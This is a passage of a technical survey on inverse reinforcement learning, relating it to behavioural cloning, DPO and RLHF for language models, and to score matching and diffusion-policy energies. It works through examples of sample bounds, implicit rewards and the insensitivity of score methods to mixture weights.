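With random transitions, δ_t measures luck, and is positive when the agent lands in a better state than expected. The likelihood loss does not depend on luck because it scores only the choice of action. The min-max loss credits the reward function with everything the demonstration collected under it, including what it collected by luck.

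Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a two-step example to show what follows from this. The agent starts in state x. Action a always takes it to state y, while action b takes it to x or y with equal probability. Only the second step has a reward, which is θ_x for action a in x, θ_y for action a in y, and zero for action b. The data consist of one demonstration, in which the agent chose b, landed in y and then chose a. The table shows the two parts of the likelihood loss, with α = 1, for two rewards and the reward halfway between them.

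| θ_x, θ_y | Min-max loss | Luck | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| −1, 3 (halfway) | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| −4, 2 | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The likelihood loss is higher at the halfway point than at either end, so it is not convex, and a descent method can stop at a local minimum that is not the global one. The loss is higher there because the halfway reward makes y much better than x. Under that reward, choosing b was a mistake, since a would have led to y for certain, and the likelihood loss penalises that choice. The min-max loss takes into account only that the agent ended up in y and collected 3. It remains convex, but with few demonstrations it can treat a lucky outcome as evidence of a good choice.

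### How many demonstrations the reward needs

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used the equivalence to apply the statistics of maximum likelihood to IRL. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known, bounded features, and that every change in the weights changes the optimal behaviour. Once the number of demonstrations n is large enough, the bound on the divergence between the learned distribution of trajectories and the best achievable one shrinks as 1/n, the rate already described for the squared error in the weights. Earlier error bounds for IRL shrank only as 1/√n and grew with the square of the horizon. Reducing the bound tenfold takes ten times as many demonstrations at the new rate, compared with a hundred times as many at the old one. Part of the improvement comes from measuring the error differently, because the old and new results do not all bound the same quantities.

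If transitions are deterministic and some reward in the class explains the expert, classical theory gives the leading term of the divergence as d/(2n), where d is the number of features and n the number of demonstrations. With 10 features and 1,000 demonstrations, that is 0.005 for a whole trajectory. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a matching lower bound. Even if the learner already knows the weights to within an arbitrarily small neighbourhood, every estimator has at least a 50% chance of a squared error of order αd/n for some weights in that neighbourhood.

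Random transitions create a gap between the bounds because they add noise to the min-max loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that the likelihood loss would close the gap, but that loss is nonconvex. They ran no experiments, and they leave open whether any IRL algorithm is both statistically optimal and computationally practical when transitions are random.

Log-loss cloning achieves the same d/n rate as IRL when the logarithm of the policy is linear in d known features, up to normalisation, so the fast rate is not a reason to prefer IRL. The two methods differ in which experts they can describe with a small d.

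### IQ-Learn

The equivalence suggests a practical shortcut. A soft Q-function determines both a policy and a reward, so a learner could fit Q alone. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, do this. For any candidate Q, with α = 1, the soft Bellman equations give a soft value V, a policy π_Q and a reward r_Q = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]. Because the best policy for r_Q is already known to be π_Q, the inner planning problem of IRL has a closed-form solution. What remains is to maximise over Q

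(average of r_Q − c·r_Q² over the expert's steps) − (1 − γ)(average of V over start states),

where c·r_Q² is a penalty on large rewards. The objective is concave in Q, so with a table of Q-values the search has no false peaks. With continuous actions V has no closed form, and Garg and colleagues train a separate policy to approximate π_Q.

This objective is cloning in disguise. For the occupancy measure of any policy, the average of V(s) − γE[V(s′)] equals (1 − γ) times the average of V at the start, because the other values cancel along each trajectory. Applying this to the expert's occupancy measure turns the objective into

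(average of log π_Q over the expert's steps) − c·(average of r_Q² over the expert's steps).

The first term is the log-likelihood that cloning maximises. Without the penalty, the objective would determine Q only up to an arbitrary function of the state, as cloning does. The penalty selects one Q and brings in the dynamics, since r_Q depends on where each action leads. Garg and colleagues use this form to train from recordings alone. When they can also run the policy, they estimate the start-state term from a mixture of the expert's steps and the learner's own, which they found more stable. The learner's experience then also shapes Q in states the expert never visited.

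That extra information seems to help when demonstrations are scarce. Given one demonstration per robot and access to the simulator, IQ-Learn came close to the expert's score on all five simulated robots. On the humanoid it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On a four-legged robot it scored 4,363, compared with 4,700 for the expert and 2,299 for GAIL.

The recovered reward is harder to judge. On a one-legged hopping robot its correlation with the true reward was 0.99, but Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which limits their use elsewhere. The two-state example shows how a penalty can produce a precise and wrong answer. As c approaches zero, IQ-Learn's policy approaches the expert's, and its reward approaches the one with the smallest average square among all those that fit:

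| | A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Reward with the smallest average square | −1.33 | −0.22 | 0.33 | −0.78 |

Under this reward, the soft value of B exceeds that of A by 0.55 instead of 2.77. If the two actions swap effects, an agent that plans with this reward heads for B only 30% of the time, compared with 80% under the true reward. The solution is unique because of the penalty, which does not come from the expert's behavior.

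### Does IRL add anything to cloning?

If cloning is IRL with the reward α log π, a sceptic can object that learning a reward and then planning with it takes more computation to reach a policy that maximum likelihood could have found directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) states the objection in terms of information. By the data processing inequality, a reward model computed from a dataset cannot contain more information about the source of the data than the dataset does, and running a policy against that reward model doesn't add any.

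One reply is that restricting the class of rewards adds prior knowledge. Suppose that in a new record of 1,000 steps, the two-state expert leaves A 150 times out of 200 and stays in B 650 times out of 800. Cloning each state separately gives a probability of heading for B of 0.75 in A and 0.81 in B. If the reward depends only on the state, the two probabilities must be equal, and the best fit for both is 800/1,000 = 0.80, which is the expert's true probability. The standard error for state A falls from 0.028 to 0.013 because the data from B now help to estimate behaviour in A.

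This is still maximum likelihood, but over a smaller family of policies. With two states, someone cloning the policy could impose the restriction by hand, but in a maze it is hard to describe the policies that suit at least one simple reward without planning. Swamy and colleagues use a maze to argue that a few routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall can be enough to learn the reward, while learning the policy directly requires information about the right direction in every cell.

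The benefit depends on the prior knowledge being right. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, computation aside, IRL is preferable when a low-dimensional reward explains the expert but the policy is hard to write down. Cloning is preferable when a simple formula describes the policy but no reward in the class produces it, as may be true of a driver who follows a fixed rule of thumb.

### How far cloning suffices

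Another reply is that IRL uses the environment's dynamics, which cloning ignores. To test this, we need to know how badly cloning does without them. Foster and colleagues obtained their bound by treating log-loss cloning as maximum likelihood over whole trajectories. Suppose the learner chooses among N policies, one of which is the expert's. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance (another measure of mismatch) between the learned and true trajectory distributions is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n, which does not depend on the horizon.

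For a deterministic expert, this gives a loss of reward of at most

8R log(2N/δ)/n,

where R is the largest total reward a trajectory can earn. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 demonstrations guarantee a loss below 1% of R, whether a trajectory has ten steps or ten thousand. The older analysis counted mistakes along the expert's trajectories and then allowed for each one to ruin the rest of the learner's. Foster and colleagues instead measure the probability that the two policies disagree anywhere on a trajectory. That probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, so nothing is lost in switching from one to the other.

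A maximum-entropy optimal expert is never deterministic, and the guarantee is weaker for random experts. The loss of reward shrinks only as 1/√n, and its size depends on how much the expert's random choices make its reward vary. In the two-state example, a learner that heads for B with probability 0.79 instead of 0.80 loses 0.028 in discounted reward, and its discounted divergence from the expert is about 0.0006. Halving the error in the policy divides the divergence by four but only halves the loss of reward. This is because the expert gives up some reward for entropy, so small departures from its policy change the reward in proportion to their size.

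Foster and colleagues also prove that when rewards can arrive at every step, no learner can improve on the bound for deterministic experts in general, even if it knows the dynamics and can query the expert during training. Knowing the dynamics can still help for particular classes of policies, such as those with separate parameters for each step.

Their experiments agree with the theory where its assumptions hold. They trained an expert network, cloned it with a network of the same architecture and varied the episode length. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the clone's normalised loss of reward did not grow with the horizon. Because the two networks share an architecture, some setting of the clone's weights reproduces the expert. When no candidate policy matches the expert, some standard bounds on the loss again grow with the horizon.

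The dynamics matter most when the expert's behaviour is hard to reproduce exactly but the reward is simple. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider a learner that picks the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall over a class of rewards, less an entropy bonus. If the true reward is in the class, the loss of reward is at most

α·(range of possible entropies) + 2·(largest error in estimating the expert's return).

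The expert's own policy is one of the candidates, so apart from the effect of the entropy bonus, the chosen policy's estimated returns cannot be worse than the expert's. Estimation error can enter twice, once in the chosen policy's shortfall and once in the expert's. The entropy bonus adds at most the first term. For linear rewards, the estimation error falls as 1/√n and involves only the average features of the demonstrations.

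This bound does not grow exponentially with the horizon as long as the features stay bounded, whereas the error from cloning can when actions are continuous. The learner can predict where its actions lead, so it can plan to stay near the expert's features. To do this, it needs a correct class of rewards and a way to plan in the real dynamics. An IRL method that used the rewards α log π would also have access to the dynamics, but by part 2 of the theorem it would return the cloned policy with all its errors.

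Reusing a learned reward after the environment changes, a last argument for IRL, also depends on restricting the reward or having further demonstrations. Without either, the learner may return log π, which depends on the old dynamics.

### Supervised fine-tuning as IRL

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. These transitions are deterministic and known. The prompts vary, but if the learner uses the recorded prompts as its start states, the two losses agree on finite data.

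Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers by maximising Σ log π(next token | text so far). This is log-loss cloning, and by part 2 of the theorem it is also IRL where the reward for each token is α log π and every unfinished text has soft value zero. Reinforcement learning on this reward with the matching entropy bonus would return the fine-tuned model unchanged.

The model's raw outputs allow a different choice of reward. A language model computes a number for each possible next token, its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising. This is the formula for π from a soft Q-function with α = 1. We can therefore read the logits as Q-values, take V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), and obtain a reward for each token:

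r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(text after adding a)

If we set V to zero for finished texts, the rewards over a whole answer add up to

log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt).

This total ranks answers to the same prompt by the model's log-probability. The individual token rewards differ from log π only by potential shaping. Fine-tuning does not determine that shaping, because adding a constant to all the logits at one position leaves every probability, and so the training loss, unchanged. A reward read from the logits may still be useful for finding answers that have relatively high probability under the model but are rarely sampled, but it contains no information about quality beyond what is already in the model's probabilities.

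The correspondence also works for energies of whole texts. Dai and Du note that the negative log-probabilities of an autoregressive model, one that predicts each element from the earlier ones, add up to an energy. In the other direction, take any reward for finished answers and work backwards:

V(s) = log Σ exp V(s plus token a), summed over the tokens a

with V equal to the reward once the answer is finished. The next-token probabilities exp(V(s plus a) − V(s)) then reproduce the energy-based model exactly. Suppose the four possible answers are xx, xy, yx and yy, and the exponentials of their rewards are 6, 1, 4 and 4. The first token is x with probability 7/15 and y with probability 8/15, although the single best answer begins with x. A next-token predictor can thus take the whole answer into account, provided the network can represent these soft values. For long answers that may be difficult,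 since V sums over every possible continuation.

Foster and colleagues found a related limit in a small language task, in which a model must close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. The clone lost more reward as the sequences grew longer. The expert network also became more complex, by a measure based on the size of its weights, so Foster and colleagues attribute the loss to a harder policy rather than to compounding error.

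Training can use samples from the model and still amount to maximum likelihood. SPIN, for example, trains a model on comparisons that treat human answers as better than the model's own. Swamy and colleagues prove that a linear version of SPIN makes the same average update as supervised fine-tuning. In effect, the model's samples estimate the partition function of its distribution over answers, which is always 1 for an autoregressive model.

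### The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

Developers often train language models on comparisons as well as examples. A person sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring answer y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where x is the prompt and σ is now the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits r to the comparisons, then trains a policy π to maximise expected reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model π₀, usually the fine-tuned model.

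This objective has the same form as the maximum-entropy one, with closeness to π₀ in place of randomness. Its solution is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ)/Z(x),

an energy-based model with π₀ as its base distribution. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = λ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + λ log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over all possible answers. But Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore substitutes the formula into the Bradley–Terry model and fits π to the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO's implicit reward is λ log(π/π₀).

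Because the implicit reward omits the term λ log Z(x), it can rank answers to one prompt but can't be used to compare answers to different prompts. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards 0 and log 4, π₀ gives each a probability of 0.5, and λ = 1. The trained policy chooses them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and the implicit rewards are −0.92 and 0.47. Adding log Z = log 2.5 = 0.92 recovers the original rewards, 0 and 1.39. If both original rewards were higher by 10, the policy and the implicit rewards would be the same. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore don't determine the overall level of the reward, so a system can't use the implicit reward to decide which of its answers are good enough to send.

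The same reasoning applies to individual tokens. DPO's implicit reward is a sum of λ log(π/π₀) over tokens, but the individual terms don't necessarily show which words made an answer good. The comparisons constrain only the totals, which are unchanged by any potential-based shaping within the answer whose potential is zero at the beginning and end.

### Why reinforcement learning can still help

For language models, IRL gains no advantage from knowledge of the dynamics, because each step just appends a token and so the dynamics are already known. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, the optimisation is exact and the policy class contains the solutions. The result holds for any amount of data, but it assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which they consider unreasonable for comparisons pooled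 from many people.

In practice, the two-stage method usually performs better. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summarising posts, using Pythia language models. To make the comparison fair, they used a reward model that had the same architecture as the policy apart from one added layer, started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same comparisons. Both methods used the DPO loss. In the online version, the current policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version had a higher win rate than offline DPO across three training runs. An online round also improved a policy that offline DPO had already trained, without new human data.

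Swamy and colleagues then tested possible explanations for the gap. Better regularisation towards the reference model could not account for all of it, since all the runs used the same regulariser. Nearly tripling the training set with new prompts barely changed the results, which counts against the idea that extra samples help by making optimisation easier. To test whether reward models make better use of varied data, the researchers trained everything on summaries from a single model, and an online round still improved the offline policy.

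A reward model that scored a whole summary with one number predicted held-out comparisons better than one whose score was a sum of token log-probabilities. DPO's implicit reward, which also includes the reference model, did worse still. The order was the same when each model was used to pick the best of many summaries. All three started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same data, so the difference came from the form of the reward.

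Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, training finds a fairly simple reward from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas offline DPO has to search among all policies. They prove that the two-stage method is maximum likelihood over this smaller set if the policy class can represent the optimal policy for the learned reward and a matching condition holds for the reward class. Their experiments support the premise, since a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as one of equal size, and a larger one brought no noticeable improvement.

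This explanation is consistent with the equivalence theorem because it identifies the assumption that fails. The two networks may be able to represent the same rewards, but training tends to find simple functions, and a simple reward can require a complicated policy. The evidence is partly by elimination and comes mainly from one task, so other causes are possible. If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as producing it. The reward would then be no simpler than the policy, and direct maximum likelihood should do as well as learning a reward.

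## Score matching: fitting an energy without its normalising constant

Maximum likelihood suits a language model because each token comes from a finite vocabulary, so one sum normalises the probabilities. A robot that sets the torques of seven joints instead chooses from a continuum. If a neural network gives each combination of torques an energy, computing the likelihood of even one demonstrated action requires the partition function for that state, which is a seven-dimensional integral. Score matching fits the energy without computing this integral, but it captures very little about how often the expert picks one kind of action over a quite different one, which is often what a reward has to explain.

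### The score

The score of a density p is the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the outcome x. For an energy-based model, log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, so

∇ log p(x) = −∇E(x).

Z is the same number for every x, so its gradient with respect to x is zero. (Statisticians more often use "score" for the derivative with respect to a parameter.) A normal distribution with mean m and variance v has the score −(x − m)/v, which points towards the mean and grows with distance from it. For a policy, x is the action and the state stays fixed, so V(s) also has zero gradient, and the score of a maximum-entropy optimal expert is the gradient of Q(s,a)/α with respect to a.

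The Fisher divergence measures how far the scores of two densities differ, on average over the data:

F(p, q) = ∫ p(x) |∇ log p(x) − ∇ log q(x)|² dx

Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, proposed fitting a model q by minimising half of this quantity. But the score of the data is unknown, and estimating a density from samples and then differentiating it is harder than the original problem.

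### Removing the unknown score

Integration by parts removes the obstacle. In one dimension, write s for the data score and ψ = −E′ for the model's. Half the Fisher divergence is

½∫p(ψ − s)² dx = ½∫pψ² dx − ∫psψ dx + ½∫ps² dx.

The last term does not depend on the model, so training can ignore it. In the middle term, s = p′/p, so ps = p′, and integration by parts moves the derivative from p to ψ:

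−∫p′ψ dx = ∫pψ′ dx

This holds if pψ goes to zero at both ends. What remains is an average over the data of

½ψ(x)² + ψ′(x) = ½E′(x)² − E″(x),

which contains neither Z nor the data score. The first term favours an energy that is flat at the data points, and the second favours one that curves upwards there. Together they place the data near the bottoms of valleys.

For a normal model with energy m(x − c)²/2, the loss is ½m² times the average of (x − c)², minus m. The best c is the sample mean. If the data have variance 4, the loss is then 2m² − m, which is smallest at m = 1/4, the inverse of the variance. Hyvärinen showed that score matching and maximum likelihood give identical estimates for normal distributions in any number of dimensions and for any sample.

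The two methods differ in general, but score matching is still consistent. With unlimited data, it recovers the data distribution if the model can represent that distribution and the optimiser finds the global minimum. The proof is that if two scores agree everywhere, the log densities differ by a constant, which is zero because both densities integrate to one. This requires a density that is positive everywhere, because comparing the density at two distant points means adding up the slopes of the log density between them. If a finite sample has hardly any data between those points, it hardly constrains the slopes.

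Hyvärinen tested score matching in simulations that separated four mixed signals using 500 to 16,000 samples. Its errors were slightly larger than those of maximum likelihood, but slightly smaller when the assumed signal distribution was slightly wrong.

The condition at the ends can fail for robots. If a motor has a maximum torque and the expert often uses it, the density stops abruptly at the limit instead of fading to zero, and the identity needs a correction.

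In d dimensions, E″ becomes the sum of the second derivatives along every coordinate, and computing it for a neural network takes d backward passes. Sliced score matching replaces this sum with the second derivative along a random direction, which takes one extra Hessian-vector product and equals the sum on average.

### Denoising

Pascal Vincent's denoising score matching (2011) avoids second derivatives altogether. Each training step does the following:

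1. Take a data point x and add normal noise, y = x + σε.
2. Compute the score of the noise, −(y − x)/σ² = −ε/σ. The learner knows this number because it drew ε itself.
3. Adjust the energy so that −E′(y) is closer to this target in squared error.

Many values of x could have led to the same y, so no energy can match every target. The best it can do is match their average, given y. This average turns out to be the score of the noised data, whose density is

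p_σ(y) = ∫ p(x) N(y; x, σ²) dx,

where N(y; x, σ²) is the normal density with mean x and variance σ². Differentiating with respect to y multiplies the integrand by −(y − x)/σ². Dividing the result by p_σ(y) gives the average of −(y − x)/σ² over all the x that could have produced y, which is what the energy learned.

Rearranging the same equation gives

average of x given y = y + σ² · (score at y).

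The score therefore points from the noisy value towards the best guess of the clean one. Suppose the data are normal with mean −4 and variance 1, and the noise has σ = 1. For y = −2 the best guess is −3, so the learned score is −1. The score of the clean data at −2 is −2. The learned score is half as large because the noise doubles the variance.

Less noise reduces this bias but makes training harder. The targets have a typical size of 1/σ, which is 10 when σ = 0.1. The clean scores in this example have a typical size of 1, so the network has to average out noise in the targets that is much larger than the signal.

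Diffusion models handle this trade-off by training on many noise levels at once, with σ as an input to the network. To generate a sample, they follow the learned scores while gradually lowering σ. Ji and colleagues train their energy for robot control with this kind of loss, at noise levels from 0.01 to 10.

### Where the negative samples come from

Most methods for fitting an energy have gradients with the same structure, as Dai and Du show. For an energy with parameters θ, the gradient of the loss is

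(average of ∇_θE over the data) − (average of ∇_θE over negative samples).

A step down this gradient lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of the negative samples. The methods differ mainly in where those samples come from.

Maximum likelihood training draws samples from the current model, usually by running a Markov chain, a long sequence of small random moves, at every training step. Contrastive divergence reduces the computation by starting the chain from the data and running it for only a few moves, but Hyvärinen notes that its estimates are generally biased even with unlimited data.

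Noise-contrastive estimation draws points from a fixed noise distribution and trains a classifier to separate them from the data. The classifier computes its odds from −E(x) − c minus the log density of the noise, where c is an extra parameter that stands for log Z. Maximum likelihood could not leave c free, because the likelihood would rise without limit as c fell. In noise-contrastive estimation, too low a c makes the classifier mistake noise for data, which raises its loss, so the best c is log Z. The discriminator in guided cost learning works the same way, with the current policy as the noise. The noise must cover the data and resemble them, since the classifier learns little from noise that is easy to recognise. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, tested the method on a signal-separation model simple enough to normalise exactly, and found that it offered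 a better trade-off between computation and accuracy than score matching, contrastive divergence or likelihood with an estimated Z.

Score matching fits the same structure. Its negative samples are the data points after one small Langevin step, a move down the energy slope plus some noise:

x′ = x − (η/2)E′(x) + √η ξ

Here ξ is standard normal and η is the step size. Expand ∇_θE(x′) around x and average over ξ. To first order in η, the difference between data and negative samples is

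(η/2)(E′∇_θE′ − ∇_θE″) = (η/2)∇_θ(½E′² − E″),

which is η/2 times the gradient of Hyvärinen's loss. As η shrinks, the negative samples end up right next to the data. Score matching can therefore correct the shape of the energy around the data, but it almost never raises an energy that is wrongly low somewhere else.

### Discrete actions

Score matching needs a gradient with respect to the variable, so it does not apply directly to discrete variables. Ratio matching instead uses the ratio p(x′)/p(x) between outcomes that differ in one variable, and Z cancels from this ratio too. In state A of the two-state example, the ratio of "go" to "stay" is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and its logarithm, 1.39, is the difference between the two actions' soft advantages. The method is unnecessary here because Z is a sum of two terms. It becomes useful when an action consists of 50 switches, because Z then has about 10^15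 terms, but each setting has only 50 neighbours that differ from it in one switch.

*Constant-Target Energy Matching* (2026) treats continuous and discrete data with a single objective. It compares pairs of points through the identity

(p(x) − p(x′))/(p(x) + p(x′)) = tanh(½(log p(x) − log p(x′))).

For "go" and "stay", both sides are 0.6. Training fits the right-hand side, computed from the model's energies, to the left-hand side. The left-hand side is unknown, but if each pair is weighted in proportion to p(x) + p(x′), expanding the squared difference between the two sides leaves only terms that can be averaged over samples, plus a constant.

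### Two clusters of actions

Suppose the expert in state A turns a dial instead of pressing a button. Settings around −4 mean "go" and settings around 4 mean "stay", and each cluster is normally distributed with variance 1. The expert still goes with probability 0.8, so the true density p gives the clusters weights 0.8 and 0.2. We compare p to a model q that has the same two clusters, each with weight 0.5.

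The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. After 1,000 recorded settings, the log-likelihood favours the true weights by about 193 on average, which leaves no room for doubt.

The Fisher divergence is only 0.0003. To see why, write r(x) for the share of the density at x that comes from the right-hand cluster. The score of either mixture is

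−x − 4 + 8r(x),

with r = 1/(1 + 4e^(−8x)) for p and r = 1/(1 + e^(−8x)) for q. Near −4 both shares are practically zero, and near 4 both are practically one, so the weights affect the score only in the gap. The two scores differ by more than 0.1 only for settings between −0.51 and 0.68. About 3 in 10,000 of the expert's settings fall there, and a record of 1,000 settings contains none of them about three times out of four.

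Score matching can estimate the weights only from these rare settings. If the weight is the only unknown, estimating it with a standard error of 0.05 takes 64 recorded settings by maximum likelihood and about 300,000 by score matching.

The inferred reward depends on which density is used. If α log p is read as the expert's preferences, going is better than staying by α log 4 = 1.39α, whereas under α log q the two are equally good. Within each cluster p and q agree almost perfectly, and under both a setting one unit from the centre is worse than the centre by 0.5α. So score matching accurately measures how precisely the expert sets the dial, but it is barely sensitive to which of the two options the expert prefers.

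*Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) gave an early statement of the problem. In *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions* (2020), Wenliang and Kanagawa then proved that for two such normal clusters the Fisher divergence goes to zero as the clusters move apart, whatever the weights. They also proved that the Fisher divergence can miss an entire cluster. If the expert always went, a model that put half its probability on "stay" would be 0.69 nats from the data in Kullback–Leibler divergence but only 0.0016 in Fisher divergence. A policy trained on the resulting energy could settle on an action the expert never took.

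The problem also occurs with discrete data. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) reports a test of a discrete version of the Fisher divergence on mixtures of two Poisson distributions, which describe counts. The divergence identified the right proportions when the two distributions overlapped, but was almost constant across proportions when they were far apart. Noise-contrastive estimation does better if its noise covers both clusters. With noise that is equally dense at −4 and 4, the odds that a setting is real are four times as high at −4 as at 4, so the classifier has to learn the weights.

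### How noise helps

Adding noise to the settings fills the gap between the clusters. The table shows the Fisher divergence between p and q with the same noise added to both.

| Noise σ | Fisher divergence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.0168 |
| 3 | 0.0124 |
| 4 | 0.0072 |
| 10 | 0.0004 |

At σ = 2 the divergence is about 50 times as large as without noise. With much more noise, both densities approach the same broad bell curve and the divergence shrinks again.

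Noise cannot add information about the weights, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q falls as the noise grows. Adding noise of a small variance τ to both densities lowers it by ½Fτ, where F is the Fisher divergence. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) credits Lyu with interpreting score matching in this way in 2009. Integrating ½F over noise variances from zero to infinity therefore gives the full 0.19 nats. Noise levels up to σ = 1 contribute less than 1% of the total, so a learner that uses only small noise misses nearly all the evidence about the weights.

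Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, proved that for two normal clusters of equal spread, in any number of dimensions, a small loss across all noise levels guarantees a small error in the weights of a diffusion model's samples. They also trained diffusion models on compressed images of handwritten ones and eights, 40% of them ones. The noise schedule sets how training and sampling divide their effort among noise levels. With a standard schedule, the generated share of ones was within 1% of the right value. With a schedule designed to spend little time at the informative levels, the error was 31%, although the individual images looked about as good.

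### What noise costs

A single noise level large enough to reveal the weights also blurs the preferences. At σ = 2, a setting one unit from the centre of its cluster appears worse by 0.1α instead of 0.5α. At σ = 4, the difference between the two clusters' centres also shrinks, from 1.39α to 0.95α. The right amount of noise depends on the data too. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) points out that at any fixed noise level, moving the clusters further apart can make the score less sensitive to their weights again. If the clusters were at −40 and 40, noise of σ = 2 would not reveal the weights.

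Training on many noise levels avoids the blur when generating actions. Sampling passes through all the levels, so the high-noise scores determine which cluster an action ends up in and the low-noise scores refine it. Training this way is less reliable for learning a reward. The undistorted preferences are in the energy at the lowest noise level, where the loss is still almost the same for any cluster weights. The sum that recovered 0.19 nats assumed that the model's densities at all levels are noised versions of one density, but this need not be true of a network that takes σ as an input. Such a network could have exact scores at σ = 2 and still give the clusters equal weight at σ = 0.01.

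*A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) makes a similar point about energies trained across noise levels, which can have the wrong proportions at every level where the clusters are still separate. It also shows that matching second derivatives as well as the score does not help, because within each cluster the second derivatives are just as insensitive to the proportions. *When Scores Learn Geometry* finds a more general imbalance. As σ shrinks, the score carries more information about where the data lie than about how probability is spread over them, by a factor that grows as 1/σ². For demonstrations, this means that low-noise scores reveal much more about which actions the expert considers than about how often it chooses each.

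When the clusters are easy to separate, counting solves the problem. The 2018 paper on deep kernels suggests running a clustering algorithm, fitting a model to each cluster and weighting each model by its cluster's number of samples. With 800 settings near −4 and 200 near 4, this gives the correct difference of log 4. But counting requires many demonstrations in the same state, and a robot with continuous sensor readings may never be in exactly the same state twice. The learner must then pool similar states, and its estimate of the expert's preference depends on which states it treats as similar.

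## Reading a soft advantage from the score of the expert's actions

Within a cluster of demonstrated actions, score matching accurately measures how fast the expert's log-density falls away from the centre. If the expert is maximum-entropy optimal, its soft Q-function falls at the same rate, so a policy trained only to imitate already contains part of a reward. Two methods from 2026 try to extract this part. One uses it to rank actions within a state, and the other goes on to infer how states compare.

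### From slopes to a soft advantage

Taking the logarithm of π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α) and differentiating with respect to the action removes V(s):

∇ log π(a|s) = ∇Q(s,a)/α

To recover Q, integrate the score along any path from a fixed action a₀ to a:

Q(s,a) = Q(s,a₀) + α × (integral of the score from a₀ to a)

The term Q(s,a₀) is a constant of integration for each state, and the score contains no information about it. If the learner can also compute V(s) = α log ∫ exp(Q(s,a)/α) da, the same constant appears in V(s) and cancels from Q(s,a) − V(s). The score therefore determines the soft advantage, but not Q or the reward.

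An example with a normal policy shows how much the missing constant can hide. A cart stands at position s on a line, and the action a moves it to s + a. The reward is −s², so the cart should be near the origin. Take γ = 0.5 and α = 1, and try a soft value of the form V(s) = k − s². Then

Q(s,a) = −s² + ½(k − (s + a)²).

Integrating exp Q over a gives V(s) = −s² + k/2 + ½ log 2π, which agrees with the guess if k = log 2π ≈ 1.84. The expert's action is normally distributed with mean −s and variance 1, so the expert jumps to the origin with some error.

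The score of this policy is −(a + s), and integrating it gives −½(a + s)² plus an unknown function of s. The true reward, −s², depends only on the position, so all of it is in the unknown function. The recovered term, −½(a + s)², is half the value of the next position. The policy favors displacements that end near the origin because of the reward the cart will collect there one step later.

If someone reversed the motor, so that action a moved the cart from s to s − a, an agent that plans with log π would still choose a close to −s and roughly double its distance from the origin at every step.

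### Fields that are not gradients

Integrating the score along any path works only if the result does not depend on the path, which requires the field to be conservative, meaning that it is the gradient of some scalar function. The true score is conservative by definition, but most diffusion policies output a vector directly, and the network's structure does not guarantee that this vector is a gradient. *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models* (Chao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard test: a smooth field S is conservative if and only if its matrix of partial derivatives is symmetric, so that ∂S_i/∂a_j = ∂S_j/∂a_i everywhere.

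Ji and colleagues point out that a field which fails this test implies cyclic preferences. Suppose the expert's action has two coordinates and a standard normal distribution, so the true score is −a, and a network learns

−a + 0.1 × (−a₂, a₁).

The extra term rotates around the origin. For three actions equally spaced on the unit circle, integrating the learned field along a straight line from the first to the second, the second to the third, or the third back to the first gives a gain of 0.087. Each action is therefore ranked above the one before it, in a cycle. Integrating along the circle instead gives a gain of 0.21 per step, so the size of a preference also depends on the path.

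The policy's behaviour would not reveal this fault. Horvat and Pfister (2024), in *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models*, show that an extra term r leaves the generated samples exactly right whenever

∇·r + r·∇ log p = 0

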